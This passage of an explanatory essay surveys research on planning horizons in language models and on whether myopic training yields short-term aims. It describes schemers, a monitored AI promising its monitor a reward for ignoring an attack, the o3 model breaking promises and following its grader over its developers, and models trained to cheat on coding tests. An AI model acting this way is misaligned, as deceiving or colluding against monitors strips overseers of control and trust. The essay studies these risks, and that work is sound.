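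Researchers usually test whether information is readable by training a probe, a small model that predicts something about the future from the network's activations. A probe can find information that the network does not use, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change some activations while it runs and see what happens to its output. To test whether it compares options, they would have to change where one option appears to lead and show that the network then switches to another. Studies of language models mostly test the two weaker claims, that the information is readable and that it is used.

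### Why predicting one token can reward forethought

Thinking ahead can improve the prediction at hand, as when a model writes "an" because it expects "accountant" to follow.

Training also rewards calculations that pay off only later, since later positions in a transformer can draw on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Trainers improve the model by computing gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change its errors. The gradients from later errors run back through attention to earlier calculations. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the errors at three successive positions, ordinary training shapes

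- the calculation at position 1 to reduce L₁ + L₂ + L₃
- the calculation at position 2 to reduce L₂ + L₃
- the calculation at position 3 to reduce L₃

For example, a model that has just read "The Eiffel Tower" can predict "is" as the next word without retrieving the tower's location. But retrieving the location right away makes "Paris" easier to predict a few tokens later, so ordinary training rewards doing it early.

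If engineers block the gradients that flow from later positions back to earlier ones, training shapes the computation at each position only to reduce that position's own prediction error. Next-token training is strictly myopic only with this change, because otherwise errors at later positions also affect the updates to earlier computation. Even with the change, a model could learn to look ahead, because anticipating the word "accountant" helps it predict "an" as the next token.

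### Cutting the gradients

Informal experiments by engineers at Conjecture suggested that cutting the gradients hurts performance more in larger models. The engineers tuned the training settings separately for each design, so the modified models probably did not do worse merely because the settings suited the ordinary models.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ran a similar test in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* to explain why activations at one position often help with later tokens. One explanation is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useless for the current token because it will help later. The other is what they call breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the results happen to be useful later as well. Training with cut gradients doesn't reward pre-caching. The difference in error between a model trained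 this way and an ordinary model, which they call the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first checked that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all. They gave small two-layer networks a series of random numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At most positions, the network only had to repeat the current number. But at each position there was a probability p that it had to output this sum instead:

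sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position, store it, and add up the stored values when the network has to output the sum.

When p was 0.01, each stored sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. The ordinary network computed it anyway, and probes could read it at a position where it had no immediate use. Its error, divided by p, was 0.096. The network with cut gradients had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a network that always outputs zero. When p was 0.3, the corresponding errors were 0.003 for the ordinary network and 1.03 for the one with cut gradients.

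In ordinary language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They measured error by cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Training with cut gradients | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

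The gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13 per cent more probability on geometric average. However, the model with cut gradients kept about 94 per cent of the improvement that comes from access to earlier positions, so most of that improvement did not require pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens an ordinary model's prediction of the current one. They trained another model that used the finished ordinary model's calculations for earlier tokens, so all of its own computation could go toward predicting the current token. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so at this size preparing for later tokens worsens current predictions very little.

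Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two kinds widened as the models grew. These runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary training, because the data set was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The models with cut gradients may therefore have had to unlearn some pre-caching, and part of the gap may come from that disruption. But the trend agrees with the Conjecture runs, and it implies that cutting the gradients as a safety measure would reduce performance most in the large models that most need a limit.

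Pre-caching is also much simpler than planning. A network that stores a sine has prepared something it may need, but it hasn't represented a future outcome and looked for a way to reach it. By the standard above, the experiments show that later calculations use earlier preparation, but they do not test whether the network compares alternatives.

Next-token training can also fail to teach a network to plan ahead when a task requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* presents a minimal planning task that is straightforward to learn, yet a transformer and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, both failed to learn it. The paper attributes the failure to teacher forcing, the usual practice of showing a network the correct text so far whenever it predicts the next token in training. For example, a network could be learning to write out routes through a maze whose only fork is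 at the entrance. Once the network has been shown the correct first turn, it can predict every later step by following the corridor, so very little of its training rewards looking ahead at the fork. Preliminary results suggest that training a network to predict several tokens in advance can fix the problem.

### Rhyming couplets

Poetry is a convenient test of planning because a rhyme at the end of a line affects which words can lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, six tokens before the model wrote the rhyme. The second line normally ended "like a starving rabbit", but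 when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended "a powerful habit".

The wording changed before the final word, so the model was using the information about the rhyme. It also had two candidates active at once, which it would need in order to compare them. But getting "habit" after suppressing "rabbit" shows only that a substitute was available, not that the model had worked out how each word would complete the line and preferred one result.

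Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. Nainani and colleagues tried the same couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. They looked for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for something recognisable, such as a word. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if it passes two tests:

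- It promotes a token that the model will write later.
- Suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

If suppressing the feature matters only just before the later token, they call the behaviour improvisation.

Gemma finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes well enough, but no feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion seem to have combined to select the word. A model can therefore produce a good rhyme without planning it. However, the tests could miss a plan, since they only detect plans that take the form of a feature promoting the planned word.

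The same model did sometimes look ahead when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that it could solve. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python because Python counts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote the "1", when it was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. In another problem, the model used a formula containing n + 2. When they suppressed a feature for the "2", the model switched to a different method, which gave wrong answers.

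These results show that the model used information about later tokens. But in both problems, the earliest feature carrying this information appeared in the first of the model's 26 layers, before the network had done much computation. The feature may reflect a learned association between "sort" and the code that usually follows, rather than a plan the model worked out for the specific problem. The model also switched between planning and improvisation on similar problems, and sometimes from one token to the next.

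Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added a scaled-up version of this difference to the activations at the end of a new line that rhymed with "sick". If the model's next line rhymed with "pain", the changed activations must have influenced a word several tokens later.

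This worked across the models, though less well in those that were already poor at rhyming. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words in the middle to suit the new ending.

The researchers also tested whether the middle words lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in that word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. Changing activations at the end of a question had a similar effect on answers, altering which noun the model gave and whether it wrote "a" or "an" just before it.

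Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models, but Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal. The two groups use different standards. Nainani and colleagues test whether the model has chosen a particular future word in advance. Maar and colleagues change the sound that the line has to match, which can affect every later word. A model that keeps attending to "wing" and picks words that suit a rhyming ending could pass their test without having chosen "sing" in advance.

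### Readable but not used

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines where in a text a model holds information about a coming rhyme, using 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes did far better than similar probes on general text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies. In all three families, the signal at the line break was strongest in the largest model.

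The researchers then tested whether the models relied on this information. They took activations from a line ending in "fear", for example, and put them in the same place in a line ending in "fright". If the model relies on the activations at that place, its next line should rhyme with "fear". These are the shares of second lines that switched to the new rhyme in the largest model of each family, with the activations replaced in every layer:

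| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B changed where it got the rhyme. Its early layers used the last word of the first line, and from around layer 30 of 62 it used the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the units that copy information from one position to another. In the other 13 models, replacing the activations at the line break had little or no effect. Those models continued to use the last word of the first line, although in most of the largest ones, information about the rhyme could also be decoded from the activations at the line break.

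The experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each, so the percentages are rough. But the difference between 67 per cent and 2 per cent is much too large to be explained by the small sample. Maar and colleagues found a second exception, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In both exceptions, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the candidate rhymes were active at the line break.

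Ma and Rui's result is a reason not to rely on probes alone. Someone who ran only the probes would conclude that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had formed a plan at the line break, but the information there has almost no influence on what the models write. The models could still be taking the rhyme into account before they reach the rhyming word, because looking back at the first line could affect every word they choose.

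In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation as planning only if it causes the model to write a particular word or concept later and shapes the text leading up to that word or concept. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that this ability increased with size. Models that could plan had features for words such as "accountant" that caused them to write "an" instead of "a". Models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters had the beginnings of this mechanism. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

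Some of these models were trained to follow instructions after next-token prediction, and this also seems to affect planning. Maar and colleagues found that this training raised their measures of planning. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B showed planning on code without it, but carried it out less well. Next-token training therefore seems to produce some look-ahead, which later training improves. However, these models were trained with ordinary gradients, so the results don't show how much look-ahead would remain under strictly myopic training.

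### Paragraphs and written reasoning

Besides planning a rhyming word, a model might have a rough plan for a whole paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read such plans from Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They took its activations at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph in two ways. One method put the activations into a copy of the model that had no other context and let it write. The other trained a simple mapping from the activations to a numerical summary of the second paragraph, then turned the summary back into text.

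They scored how similar each reconstruction was to the real paragraph:

| Source of the reconstruction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| Activations placed in a blank copy | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained mapping from the activations | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of a whole answer from the activations at its start, and they got the rough subject about half the time. The trained mapping got at least the general field right 76 per cent of the time, but it reproduced a moderate amount of detail in only 3 per cent of cases. The activations were about as informative as seeing the first five tokens.

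In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, they measured when information about the next paragraph appears. The reconstructed text's similarity to the next topic was only 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 just after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic because information about the next paragraph seems to appear only once the model reaches the break.

These results show that the information is readable, but Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how far the model relies on it. The prompts also specified the topics, so the information about the next subject may come only from the prompt. Details that the prompt did not supply would be better evidence of a plan, but the reconstructions recovered few of them.

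Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict a chosen target. Instead, they compress large groups of activations into a small set of codes and measure how much one code reveals about another. If A is the code for what a model computes before it answers and B is the code for a later part of the answer, the measure is their mutual information:

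I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of codes, and p(a, b) is how often the pair occurs together. If each code has two equally likely values and the two always match, the mutual information is 1 bit, because knowing one code tells you the other. If the codes are unrelated, it is 0. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the number only to compare different parts of the same task, not as an amount of planning.

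In one study, how far ahead models planned depended on the task. When a task such as finding a path required looking further ahead, the activations before the answer contained information about tokens beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the activations contained information mostly about the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them slightly less short-sighted.

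They also found that models keep information about correct answers they do not give. A network that compares alternatives would need this information, but so would any next-token predictor, because it has to assign a probability to every plausible continuation. It therefore needs to represent several of them even if it never works out where each one leads. The finding shows that alternatives can be read from the model, but not that the model compares them.

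Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another chance to plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs of what comes later in this reasoning. If a model had a precise plan for the whole solution from the start, the probes should detect it early. The main finding is that precise planning is "myopic", which suggests that models work out much of the solution as they write.

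### Game-playing networks without built-in search

The strongest evidence of inner planning comes from games. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally combines this network with a built-in search, but the researchers examined the network alone, which chooses a move without simulating any. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe of the network could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Activations on the squares involved in later moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. The network therefore used information about future moves, and Ma and Rui cite the study as mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead.

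Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, and Bush and colleagues in 2025, studied networks that play it without any planning module. These networks are recurrent, so they carry activations over from one step to the next and can keep working on a problem. Giving them extra computation before they moved helped them solve more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network had learned to get extra computation by moving in circles when a level was hard.

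Both groups could read future actions or their effects from the activations, and changing this information changed what the networks did. Bush and colleagues also found that their network's computation resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to showing comparison, although the resemblance to search rests on a qualitative analysis.

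None of these game-playing networks was trained myopically. Leela's network learned from complete games and their results, and the Sokoban networks earned reward for finishing whole levels. The studies therefore do not show that a network would learn to plan if training ignored everything beyond the next move. They count most directly against the assumption that a system has no planner unless its designers build one, because they show that a network can learn to plan without a planning module.

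### How far ahead the networks look

The horizons that researchers have measured are short:

| Network and task | Distance | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 choosing "a" or "an" (Hanna and Ameisen) | 1 token | Used |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | 6 tokens | Used, with two candidates active |
| Gemma-2-2B sorting a list (Nainani and colleagues) | 8 tokens | Used |
| Gemma 3 27B writing couplets (Ma and Rui) | About 8 tokens | Used |
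| Llama 3.2 3B starting a paragraph (Pochinkov and colleagues) | Information worth 5 to 10 tokens | Readable |
| Leela choosing a chess move | 2 turns | Used |
| Recurrent networks playing Sokoban | Later moves in the same level | Used, with signs of search |

At 50 tokens a second, a model would write eight tokens in about a sixth of a second and more than four million in a day. These experiments show no internal plan that comes close to covering days.

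But the experiments could not have detected such a plan, because they tested only for a planned rhyme, paragraph or move. A single representation might also stand for a large project, just as one slot in a memory buffer can stand for a long sub-plan. Most of the language models were far smaller than the most capable systems of 2026, and look-ahead increased with model size in several studies. Assuming that the largest models also look only a few tokens ahead would therefore be unsafe.

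A language model can also keep a long plan in its written reasoning or notes, so an agent that works for days can plan days ahead even if the model never plans past the next line of text internally.

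## Whether training for short-term reward produces short-term aims

A network that reasons about the distant future may still have aims only for the near future. evhub's defence of myopic agents depends on this possibility, since the imitator he describes reasons about distant events but has no aims for them. A developer who relies on a limit learned in training therefore needs to know whether short-term reward produces short-term aims.

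Training selects for behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Carlsmith compares trained systems to engineers who design widgets for a company. One engineer wants to make good widgets, another wants a good performance review for its own sake, and a third wants the review only because it will bring a raise and eventually a nicer house. As long as the company rewards good widgets, all three do the same work.

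A system like the engineer who loves reviews would care about reward in the current episode and nothing after it. A system like the house-buyer would earn reward now to get something later, and Carlsmith calls it a schemer if it does so to gain power. He adds that training on reward does not guarantee that a system cares about reward at all.

Myopic training discourages a system's long-term aims only when acting on them lowers its reward during training. Suppose trainers reward a stamp-collecting system every evening for that day's stamps. If it passes up stamps today to collect more tomorrow, its reward falls and training corrects it. But a system that aims to collect stamps forever may never face such a choice in training, or it may hide its aim, as the robot on the grid did.

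### Whether unlimited aims are simpler

If training favours simple solutions, a network may learn an aim without its deadline, because "collect stamps" is a shorter instruction than "collect stamps until 11.59 tonight". This argument holds only if instructions that are shorter in English are also simpler for a network. A network that deals with only one day's stamps may not represent tomorrow's stamps, and would then need something extra to pursue them.

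Short-term reward also doesn't directly encourage long-term aims, since caring about next week earns no reward today. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a schemer pursues reward only because reward serves its long-term goal, so it has to keep checking that this is still true. If it is always true during training, this extra reasoning never affects behaviour and may gradually disappear, leaving a system that simply pursues reward.

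Training could still push a system towards long-term aims indirectly. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, so it earns less reward than it could. Training could raise its reward either by making it want all stamps or by making it care about having blue stamps in the future, since it might then collect every colour to avoid being modified. Which happens depends partly on which change to the network is easier. However, small increases in the system's planning horizon may not raise its reward. The robot on the grid began to deceive its trainers only once γ passed about 0.68, so a small increase from zero would have earned it nothing.

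A language model may also pick up long-term aims from the people whose text it learns to predict, since a model that imitates someone with long-term plans may act on those plans. Human judges are another possible source. If a judge scores each new software feature by how many users they expect it to eventually attract, a system could learn to aim for more users, even though every score arrives immediately.

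### A button that costs the next episode

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* uses an example to show how an agent with strictly short-term aims could still act as if it cared about the future. The agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. A safely myopic agent should press it, because not pressing gives up reward now for more later, as deception does.

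For an agent that weights the next episode by γ, pressing is worth

1 − 10γ

The value of pressing is positive only if γ is below 0.1. At γ = 0.2, the effective horizon is only 1.25 episodes, but pressing is worth −1, so the agent doesn't press.

An agent with γ = 0 should press, but it may know that an identical agent faced the same choice in the previous episode. The current agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy chose, which is called superrationality, it will therefore prefer to refrain, by a margin of 9. Refraining also benefits its successor, even though the agent has no concern for it.

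The copies need not be identical. Let a be the probability that the previous agent pressed if this one presses, and b the probability that it pressed if this one refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b, so the agent refrains whenever a − b is more than 0.1. An agent that considers only the effects of its choice presses, because it cannot change the past and so treats a and b as equal.

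Uncertainty about the date can have the same result. In another version, pressing still gives +1, but it also gives −10 to every agent after time step 1,000. Suppose the agent doesn't know what step it is at and thinks there is a probability p that step 1,000 has passed. If the penalty also falls on an agent that presses after that step, pressing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − 10) = 1 − 10p

The agent doesn't press the button if p is above 10 per cent. If it knows only that the run has N steps and that it is equally likely to be at any of them, p is (N − 1,000)/N, which passes 10 per cent when N exceeds 1,111. In a run of 1,200 steps, p is about 17 per cent, so an agent that cares only about the present step doesn't press the button. A system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might deceive its trainers for a similar reason.

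Short-term aims can also be unsafe. An agent could, at each step, pursue the aim "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term aim, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that cannot reason in these ways. They would always act against the interests of their copies when doing so increased their own reward, never be uncertain about who they were or what time it was, and never turn themselves into agents that reason differently. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, has some of these properties. But it could expect to get more reward by becoming superrational, so it might change itself.

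One commenter thought ordinary reinforcement learning would teach agents to press if training included enough similar situations, because it reinforces individual actions. The commenter was less confident about agents that suspect they are in a simulation, and expected selection among whole agents to encourage cooperation between copies.

### Traders that could help their successors

The dispute over whether copies of the one-day trading agent would help their successors involved the same kind of choice. Suppose each day's copy can spend 1 to prepare a trade that earns the next day's copy 10. Over a hundred days, copies that always prepare a trade spend 100 and receive 990, a net average of 8.9 a day. If no copy prepares a trade, they all earn nothing. But a copy that finds a trade waiting can defect by collecting the 10 and spending nothing, which leaves it with 10 instead of 9. Its predecessor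 has already shut down and can't punish it.

Each side is right about a different kind of training. Let R(x | y) be the daily profit of version x when version y traded on all the earlier days. If each version follows copies of itself, the owner is comparing values of R(x | x). This is 9 for the version that prepares trades and 0 for the version that doesn't, so the owner keeps the one that prepares trades.

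Training could instead compare choices made in the same circumstances. One critic proposed a score that does this:

R(x | x) − the highest R(m | x) that any version m could achieve

The helpful version now scores 9 − 10 = −1, because a defector in its place would earn 10. The selfish version scores 0 − 0 = 0 and wins.

The critic also noticed a loophole. A trader could set a trap that made any successor lose 3 if it stopped preparing trades. Defecting would then earn only 7, and the helpful version would score 9 − 9 = 0, the same as the selfish one. The other side doubted that anyone could set such a trap by trading stocks, and the critic agreed that doing so would probably require an AI with more options.

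### Selection across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested both kinds of selection in small simulations. In one, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

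Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that planned ahead would cooperate if the discount factor γ were above 0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect. With ordinary training, the agent almost always defected.

They then added an outer loop, a second training process that chooses among agents while the first trains them. It ran many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With the outer loop, the agents often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

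The outer loop ranked agents by their reward in a single round, but that reward depended on what each agent had done in the round before. A steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector earns −½, so the cooperator ranks higher. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every round. By contrast, an outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

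Without any outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to choose a favourable starting point. When the agent defects repeatedly, most of its defections follow earlier ones and earn −½. Its average reward for defecting then falls until cooperating looks about as good. By averaging rewards, the agent comes to treat its present action as a sign of its past one, much like the superrational agent with the button.

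Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. When an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever agent arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own ranking. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time under one combination of a small population and very frequent selection.

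The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where the outer loop selected for accurate predictions of what readers would click. The loop improved accuracy, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the audience faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, the loop caused extra change only when that accuracy was above 60 per cent.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. But developers still run a weak outer loop when they choose among versions of a model and adjust its training according to results. A reply under *Open Problems with Myopia* later cited the prisoner's dilemma test to explain the button, and other researchers have proposed using it to test language models for consequence-blindness.

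More recent evidence suggests that the training horizon often shapes behaviour as intended. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), transformers trained only on immediate progress behaved most like a policy called KG, which picks actions by their expected benefit one step ahead. Those trained on the final outcome behaved most like the policy that is best for the whole task. As γ rose, behaviour shifted from the first policy to the second between 0.5 and 0.7. These results show how the networks acted on the task, but several aims could explain the same actions.

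### How far a reward-seeker's aims extend

Even if a system learns to pursue reward, its aims may extend further than its trainers intended. Redwood Research argues that training could equally produce several related aims. A system might care about the reward for the whole episode, or only about the reward credited to its current action. It might also care about remaining in use, even when that means giving up reward.

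Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action then gets the same credit, so a system that cares only about the credit for its current action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. MONA gives each step its own approval, which favours the narrower aim, though it might also produce a collection of habits with no single aim. Redwood Research thinks the narrower aim may be safer, because seizing power with one action would be almost impossible.

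A system that cares about the whole episode is more dangerous if it believes the episode is long. It has no time to take control of anything if it expects its reward as soon as it finishes one small task, but taking control could be the best way to earn reward if it believes its entire deployment is one episode. An episode may also continue after a conversation ends, because different pieces of work may share one reward.

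Distant incentives are harder to rule out. Suppose one AI monitors another, and the monitored AI promises that if the monitor ignores its attack, it will reward the monitor after taking over. Keeping the promise would take almost none of its resources. A monitor that cares only about reward it receives before the episode ends would gain nothing from the offer. But a monitor that cares about reward for this episode, whenever it arrives, might accept, because there is no limit on how far ahead it plans.

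Redwood Research calls this possibility speculative and says that such a system could behave much like a schemer. It suggests developers could delete the monitor's records so that nobody can later use them to train the monitor with a reward. A future AI might still find a way to reward the monitor that takes more resources.

Copies of an AI might cooperate for similar reasons, and so might the same AI at successive steps. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that accept help and never return it, like the selfish traders. But an AI in full control of its reward could return the help at so little loss to itself that even a slight inclination to do so might be enough for cooperation.

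Short-term aims may also change when a system thinks about them. Redwood Research expects that if a system has mostly short-term aims and a few long-term ones, the long-term ones will tend to become dominant, because only they give the system much reason to shape its own future aims. This argument is theoretical, and it applies most to systems that can reflect at length or pass on their conclusions through memory.

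### Measuring what a model does for reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how much reward itself guides a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The more the model's behaviour follows the new belief, the more reward-seeking it is.

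The obvious way to test for reward-seeking is to mention the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt included a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But other models recognised such notes as a test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted.

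The researchers therefore changed the belief through further training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

(how often the first copy uses the compact style) − (how often the second copy does)

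A positive number means the model follows the grader more than the leaders. The conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same style and adopt it to please them.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, a model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method identified the right party in most tests, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model had learned its role poorly.

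They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capability training, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, while their behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. This is how often each version broke its promise:

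| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite, so the late version usually followed the grader's preference over its developers'. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On short programming tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had probably learned something broader than those methods.

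This is good evidence that training on reward can make a model care more about what earns reward, but it does not show how far ahead the model's aims extend. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect a later goal, so their measure would not distinguish the two. The o3 results also come from a single training run that was not designed to be myopic.

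The method has other weaknesses. The invented documents may change more than the intended belief, and a model may fail to recall that belief during a complicated task. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

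## Whether a limit can be checked before a system is used

Engineers can check a structural limit by examining a design. To check a learned limit, they have to test a trained model, and the result may not hold for the next version. Each kind of limit also leaves something that the design alone does not settle:

| Limit | What engineers can confirm before training | What they would still have to find out |
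|---|---|---|
| Cut-off after N steps | The number of steps and the time each one covers | Whether another component estimates later results |
| Memory buffer with k slots | The number of slots | How much time one slot comes to cover |
| Sealed room | What ends an episode | What the agent comes to believe about its reward |
| Myopic training | Which rewards affect the updates | Whether the trained model has longer-term aims |

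In MONA, for example, engineers can confirm that no update uses later rewards and that the overseer never sees an action's results. These checks show that the training is myopic, but not that the resulting system is. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, agreed that the method mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not a model that has a bad goal from the start and behaves well throughout training.

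No line of code in a large language model sets a planning horizon, but engineers can work out how many calculation steps the model can do in a row before it has to output text.

### Why long calculations pass through text

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. The calculation for a token can also use the calculations for earlier tokens. Results therefore move up through the layers and forward to later tokens. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs a token and then takes it as input.

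Suppose a model has 26 layers, each layer can do one step of a puzzle, and the puzzle takes 100 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do at most 26 steps before it writes a token, so it has to write down intermediate results at least three times. Wider layers would not help, because they add calculations side by side, not one after another. Overseers can read what the model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

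Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure at Google DeepMind. They did not simply count layers, because it is unclear what counts as one and some layers do more than others. Instead, they describe a network as a circuit, a graph of simple operations that each combine two numbers or transform one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the depth of f is that of the shallowest one:

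depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Only circuits of a reasonable size count. Otherwise a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

Researchers find the opaque serial depth by marking the points in the circuit that people can read, such as written tokens, and measuring the longest path that passes through none of them.

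Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add four numbers | Replace negatives with zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. The four units in a layer also work at the same time, so they don't increase the depth. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

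Suppose a system runs this network three times and feeds each output back in as the next input. The whole computation is 27 steps deep, but the opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read what passes between the runs, and 27 if they can't.

### Bounds for real models

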